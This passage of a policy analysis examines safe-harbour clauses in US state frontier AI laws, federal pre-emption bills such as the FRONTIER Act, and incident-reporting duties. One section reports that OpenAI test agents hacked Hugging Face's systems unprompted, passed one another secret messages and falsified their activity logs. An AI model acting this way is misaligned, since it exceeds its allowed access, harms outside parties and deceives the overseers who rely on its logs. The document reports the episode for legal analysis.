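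The most direct court challenge has been to Colorado's 2024 AI Act. xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* reports that the court allowed the department to join. The department claimed that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by encouraging discrimination, and did not rely on a conflict with federal AI rules. Colorado replaced the law in May, but a federal proposal in July still singled it out, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

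In August, the Justice Department supported xAI in a separate challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). No federal lawsuit against the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois appears to have followed. A second group in the department, unlike the Litigation Task Force, coordinates the department's own AI enforcement, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

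xAI's own claims against Colorado are a better indication of what the frontier laws may face. It argued that compulsory disclosures violated its freedom of speech, and that Colorado was regulating conduct outside the state. A developer could make similar arguments against the duty to publish a frontier AI framework. A compliance-by-reference clause would not answer them, because even a state law that perfectly matched federal rules would have to respect freedom of speech.

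### Bills in Congress

Several proposals would do what the executive order cannot. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party.

The bill would displace state law outright on the subjects it covers. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Despite the word "new", the bill appears to displace existing laws too, since the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office also said the bill would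 "federalize" them. General laws, rules on the use of AI and laws protecting children would remain. State whistleblower protections probably would too, since they are not among the three displaced subjects.

In return, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create federal duties that are stricter than California's in several ways. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Large developers would need yearly audits, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued.

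The bill would also solve the *Buckman* problem for these duties. States would lose the power to set these duties, but a state attorney general who opted in could receive federal incident reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules. The state would normally have to notify federal officials before suing, and a federal case over the same violations would pause the state's case.

A developer could not satisfy the FRONTIER Act by signing the EU Code or a CAISI agreement. The bill contains a safe harbour for the independent organisations that would assess the largest developers' safety measures. These assessors would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. An assessor that followed the Act and the regulations could not, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct. This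 protection has the same basic form as a compliance-by-reference clause, but it covers assessors instead of developers.

| Proposal | Effect on state law | Deemed compliance for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, House draft of June 2026 | Displaces laws on AI development outright for three years | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 | Displaces frontier duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting outright | None apparent |
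| Trahan's planned revision of the FRONTIER Act | Displaces only less stringent state laws | None reported |
| Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 | Displaces only state laws that conflict with it | None reported |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws | None reported |

Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes Blackburn's approach. Her draft would leave other state laws in place, so the state clauses could still be useful under it. They would be of little use under the original FRONTIER Act. Its 72-hour deadline and broad definition of incidents would make it a strong candidate for designation in California and New York, but it would also displace the reporting duties that developers would use the designation to meet.

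Trahan's revision could make the clauses useful again. If Congress displaced only weaker state laws, the federal 72-hour deadline would probably replace California's 15-day one, while New York's 72-hour deadline might survive. New York could then designate the federal rule so that developers had to prepare only one report. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

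None of these proposals is close to becoming law in its present form. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will expire. Democrats will then control both chambers. There is also demand for federal rules outside Washington. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

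### State law ending before federal rules begin

In June 2026 OpenAI published a federal blueprint that would turn the main state duties into federal law and then pre-empt state law. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected that Congress can end a state duty in a single sentence but needs much longer to build a working replacement. It warned that state law could disappear before the federal system was able to function, because there were no agreed tests for risks such as loss of control and no established body of certified assessors.

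Definitions can also take years to settle. The institute points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, officials had still not decided what counts as a reportable incident. Even a compulsory federal test may not fill the gap, because under OpenAI's blueprint a developer could release its model if CAISI failed to finish testing it before a deadline.

The FRONTIER Act's timetable shows how long the gap could last. Suppose Congress enacted it on 1 March 2027 and state duties ended that day. The same-day end is an assumption, because Trahan's summary gives no separate starting date for section 9.

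- By 28 August 2027, the Commerce Department would have to issue rules on frameworks and assessors and set up a channel for incident reports.
- By 1 March 2028, existing large developers would have to publish their frameworks and hire auditors.
- The largest developers would have to hire a licensed assessor within a year after the department licensed the first one able to take on the work. The bill sets no deadline for that first licence.

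California's framework duty, in force since January 2026, would end a year before its federal counterpart had to begin. The Illinois duty, due to start in January 2028, would never take effect. Developers might follow their published frameworks anyway, but for up to a year neither the states nor the federal government could penalise them under these laws for failing to do so. For incident reports, the gap could last almost six months. The bill sets no delay for transparency reports, so they are less of a concern.

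Supporters of pre-emption reply that a national rule needs a clear start date. If state duties ended only when federal officials declared their system ready, companies would not know which rules to prepare for, and a slow agency could keep both sets in force for years. Waiting also creates a political problem. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, argued that pre-emption becomes harder as states pass more differing laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to restrict a dangerous model, and those powers would not depend on the first assessors being in place.

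This is a good argument for a clear date, but not for an early one. Congress could end each state duty on the day the matching federal duty starts to apply. In the example, California's framework rule would last until 1 March 2028, and developers would know the date in advance. For the assessments, where the bill cannot give a date, Congress could leave any comparable state duty in force until the first developer had hired an assessor.

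The state clauses already follow this order, because a state duty applies until a developer switches to an accepted federal rule. However, California and New York can withhold acceptance indefinitely, which is the drawback for supporters of a single national rule.

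## Whether the clauses remove duplicate work or remove protection

A safe-harbour clause can be lawful and still be bad policy. The main argument for these clauses is that they save companies from repeating the same work for several governments. nomadsvagabonds objected in 2025 that this argument confuses harmonisation with substitution. Harmonisation aligns definitions and reduces paperwork while leaving each government able to enforce its own law, whereas substitution lets a company comply with one set of rules instead of another. How much a state needs either depends on how much work the laws duplicate.

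### The cost of complying with three similar laws

Measured figures for the cost of this duplication are hard to find. Lehane warned California about duplication in 2025 but did not estimate its cost. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* says the three state laws share a core template but gives no figure either. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) advises developers to build a single compliance programme for all three states and to plan for the shortest reporting deadline.

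In November 2025, large companies were still working out which policies California's law required them to disclose and how to do so without revealing trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Puzzle Over California AI Safety Rules* (2025). But a company that has done this work for California has mostly done it for New York and Illinois too.

The large costs that OpenAI has described are for safety engineering, not duplicate compliance work. OpenAI said in August 2026 that stronger security for testing and training had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A company only has to secure its test environment once, however many governments require it.

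The clauses also leave most of the repeated filings in place. Once all three laws are fully in force, a large developer on the default schedule could send 12 summaries of internal risks a year, four to each state. A critical safety incident would add four reports, two of them in Illinois. In California and New York, a designated federal standard could replace only the incident reports, which should be rare. The states could probably save developers more work by agreeing on a common form for the risk summaries.

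Duplication could become a bigger problem if the laws diverge or cover more companies. Crowell & Moring cites a projection that about 30 models will pass the states' computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California has one way to limit divergence. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the Act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the Act's purposes, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). With shared definitions, a company could send the same report to several governments, and each could still enforce its own law.

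### Rewards for companies that have already joined

Lehane also argued that states should give developers a reason to work with expert bodies. But five leading developers already have agreements with CAISI, and four of them have signed the whole EU Code. Rewarding them would not bring in anyone new. The incentive could still matter for Meta, which has done neither, and for newer companies as more of them pass the computing threshold.

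A better argument is that legal protection would keep companies in voluntary testing programmes. A developer can presumably withdraw when the tests become inconvenient, but it might stay if leaving meant losing the protection. This works only if the protection ends when the developer leaves, which Senate Bill 3444 does not specify.

The strength of the incentive also depends on how much the state gives up. A company with billions of dollars in revenue would be unlikely to join a testing programme to avoid one short incident report. It might well join to avoid liability for a disaster, but the victims would then bear the losses.

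Rewarding agreements could also favour established companies. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter safety rules could create a "moat" around companies such as OpenAI because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for them. A clause that accepts CAISI agreements could have a similar effect because the centre is small and might not have room for every newcomer. Established developers with agreements would then escape state duties that newer competitors still had to meet.

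### Standards that change after a state accepts them

An outside standard may weaken after a state accepts it, and the state may take months to respond. But the standard may also improve faster than a legislature can act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticised California's law for lacking "updateability" and argued that a federal law should let agencies set standards.

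Governor Newsom's spokesperson Tara Gallegos told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated". That is partly true, because the Department of Technology reviews parts of it every year. But the department can only recommend changes to the legislature, and its review covers only the three definitions of models and developers. It does not have to consider whether the definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow, although that definition caused the controversy in July 2026.

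Federal officials can sometimes move faster, as the White House task force did in October when it told companies to report AI incidents. A state could designate specific federal guidance as a way to comply without waiting for its legislature to amend the law.

However, the enacted clauses let developers choose whether to rely on a federal standard, so the clauses are more likely to loosen developers' obligations than to tighten them. If federal guidance became stricter than the state's rule, a developer could withdraw its declaration and return to the state's rule. If the guidance became weaker, the developer would have good reason to keep its declaration until the state revoked its acceptance. A binding federal rule would remove this choice, but it would apply to developers even if the state had no clause.

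A state could require developers that choose an outside standard to stay with it for at least a year. Fewer developers would then probably choose one, especially if they expected the standard to become stricter.

### Reports the state would lose or gain

California would lose the incident reports of developers that rely on a designated federal standard. The Act lets state officials pass reports to the federal government, but it cannot make a federal agency send reports to the state.

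This matters most in an emergency. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the state's cybersecurity centre was preparing procedures to bring the right agencies together when a developer reports a serious AI incident (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). The centre also coordinates with the FBI, infrastructure operators and private security companies. The centre can do little of this if the developer reports only to a federal agency that does not forward the report.

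On the other hand, the reports that California requires contain little detail. A federal evaluator with access to the model might find out how the failure happened and whether competing models could fail the same way. At the same hearing, John Lindsay of OpenAI said the company had begun sharing lessons from the July incident with the American and British AI institutes. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures would probably be more useful than what the state would receive under Senate Bill 53.

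A company that gives access voluntarily can limit what outsiders examine. According to Mission Local, OpenAI let outside researchers study the July incident, but only over an 18-day period, and they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards worked. A statutory report contains less, but the company cannot negotiate which questions to answer. A state can get some of both by accepting the federal report and requiring a copy, as New York does.

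### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in internal testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without any person directing the attack. Snow told the August hearing that the incident did not meet the threshold in Senate Bill 53 and that the state had learned of it through voluntary disclosure. Lindsay declined to give the incident a legal classification while OpenAI's investigation continued.

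Three of the four events in California's definition require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and nothing public suggests that the intrusion caused any of these.

The fourth event, a model deceiving its developer, is harder to dismiss because it does not require harm. The California Assembly's briefing for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), omits this event from its summary of the reporting duty.

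The agents left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reported. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, so the exclusion may not apply. The definition also requires that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which is less clear. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, but OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. Bauer-Kahan questioned Snow about the law's thresholds, but neither mentioned deception. The state's conclusion may be right, but Snow did not explain why the fourth event did not apply.

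If the state is right, OpenAI had no duty to report the incident to California, so no compliance-by-reference clause could have removed one. Depending on its design, a clause could still have added a reporting duty or removed one of OpenAI's other duties.

- *No clause.* OpenAI would have owed California no incident report. It would still have had to follow its published framework, which must cover cybersecurity and the risks of models used internally.
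- *California's clause.* The clause had no effect in practice because the state had not designated a federal standard. But suppose it had designated one that also covered serious intrusions into other companies' systems, and OpenAI had declared that it would follow it. OpenAI would then have had to report the incident to the federal agency, and failing to do so would have violated California law.
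- *Acceptance on signature.* OpenAI had signed the EU Code and had an agreement with CAISI, so under its own 2025 proposal it would have counted as compliant with all of California's requirements. The state could not have penalised it for failing to follow its framework. Any report that the Code required would have gone to the European AI Office.
- *Immunity from suit.* Senate Bill 3444 would not have protected OpenAI because the harm was apparently far below the bill's threshold. Hugging Face could still have sued under ordinary law.

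California's clause would have added a duty only for a developer that chose the broader federal standard. The legislature would have to widen its own definition of a reportable incident to make reporting compulsory for every developer. In August, OpenAI asked for the law to cover this kind of conduct. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A wider definition could still exclude minor incidents, for example by covering only attacks on systems outside the company.

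### A hypothetical incident that California's law covers

Suppose a large developer carelessly loses control of a model during a test. The model disables hospital computer systems across California, and 120 patients die. The developer has signed the EU Code, has a suitable agreement with CAISI, and has produced the safety protocol that Senate Bill 3444 requires. The developer learns at once that its model is responsible but tells no authority, even though other patients are still in danger.

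Without a safe-harbour clause, the developer violates California's 24-hour and 15-day reporting duties. The attorney general can seek civil penalties, and the patients' families can sue for negligence.

Suppose the developer has declared under California's clause that it will follow a designated federal rule with the same two deadlines. By failing to follow the federal rule, it violates California law, and the families can still sue. If it had reported to the federal agency on time, it would have complied with California's reporting rules. But the state's emergency office might not have known for the first few days why the hospital systems had failed.

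If signing were enough to count as compliance, the developer would be protected from state penalties even though it had warned nobody. The European Commission might act if EU law covered the model, but California could not make it do so. The families could still sue, because the 2025 proposal did not include immunity from injury claims.

Under a clause like the one in Senate Bill 3444, the families' negligence claims would fail unless they could prove the developer was at least reckless. The immunity would not by itself cancel a separate state reporting duty. The state might still collect a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, while the families received nothing for losses that could be far larger.

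| Design | July 2026 intrusion | Hypothetical deaths in hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| No clause | No incident report due, on the state's reading; other duties apply | Report due to California; penalties and negligence claims possible |
| California's clause | No effect without a designation; a broader federal standard could add a duty | Report due to the federal agency; penalties and negligence claims possible |
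| Acceptance on signature | No state incident report; other state duties also count as met | No state penalty, even if the developer reports to nobody; negligence claims possible |
| Immunity from suit | Harm apparently too small for the shield | Negligence claims fail; separate reporting duties remain |

If a court decided that the agents' deception in July did meet California's definition, the designs would have led to different results in that case too. Without a safe-harbour clause, OpenAI would have had to file a report with the state, but under its own 2025 proposal it would not have.

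### Six drafting choices and their costs

A legislature that wants a safe-harbour clause has to make six choices. In each, the option that protects the public better also has a drawback.

1. *Compliance or signature as the trigger.* If the clause requires actual compliance, a company cannot gain protection from a promise it then breaks. But somebody has to check, and companies face more uncertainty because a court may later decide that they fell short. Anyone can verify a signature in minutes. The state can reduce the uncertainty by accepting only standards with definite requirements, such as a reporting deadline, although this excludes useful guidance that relies on professional judgment.

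2. *Equivalence for each duty.* Comparing the rules duty by duty prevents a strict audit requirement from making up for a missing emergency warning. It also leaves developers with every state duty that the outside standard does not match, so they save less work. The state agency needs enough expertise to make the comparison and has to repeat it when either text changes.

3. *A public decision by a named agency.* Developers know before an incident whether the state accepts a standard, and outsiders can object before it does. However, a slow or cautious agency can block a perfectly good standard, as California's and New York's agencies could under their current laws. A legislature could let developers apply for a decision and require an answer within 180 days, as the federal children's privacy programme does. The agency would then need staff to meet the deadline, and a rushed review might miss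 a serious gap.

4. *Copies of reports to the state.* A copy costs the developer very little and lets the state respond to an emergency. But the state must store sensitive information securely, and every additional recipient creates another chance of a leak. Some federal reports may contain classified information that the developer cannot share. The state could accept a redacted copy in those cases, but it should still require the date, the type of incident and any immediate danger to the public. Even that minimum could conflict with a federal secrecy rule.

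5. *Automatic loss of protection.* If a developer breaks the outside standard, its protection for the affected duty should end without a separate state decision. Otherwise, a slow agency could leave a company protected after a serious breach. But the company may not know that it has lost protection until the state sues, particularly if the standard is vague. A weakened standard needs different treatment because companies that followed it have done nothing wrong. They should not lose their protection overnight, as the members of the EU-US Safe Harbour did. A short transition period, perhaps 60 days, would give companies time to return to the state's rule, but the weaker standard would remain acceptable during those 60 days.

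6. *No effect on civil liability.* Injured people can still seek compensation, and developers keep a financial reason to do more than the standard requires. But the clause becomes a weaker incentive to join outside testing, and a company that followed every rule may still face an expensive lawsuit. California's Senate Bill 813 offers a compromise by making certain audits relevant evidence in court without making them conclusive. A careful company could use its audit to defend itself, and an injured person could still show that the company had been negligent. The compromise would not spare the company the cost of a trial, and a jury might give too much weight to a poor audit.
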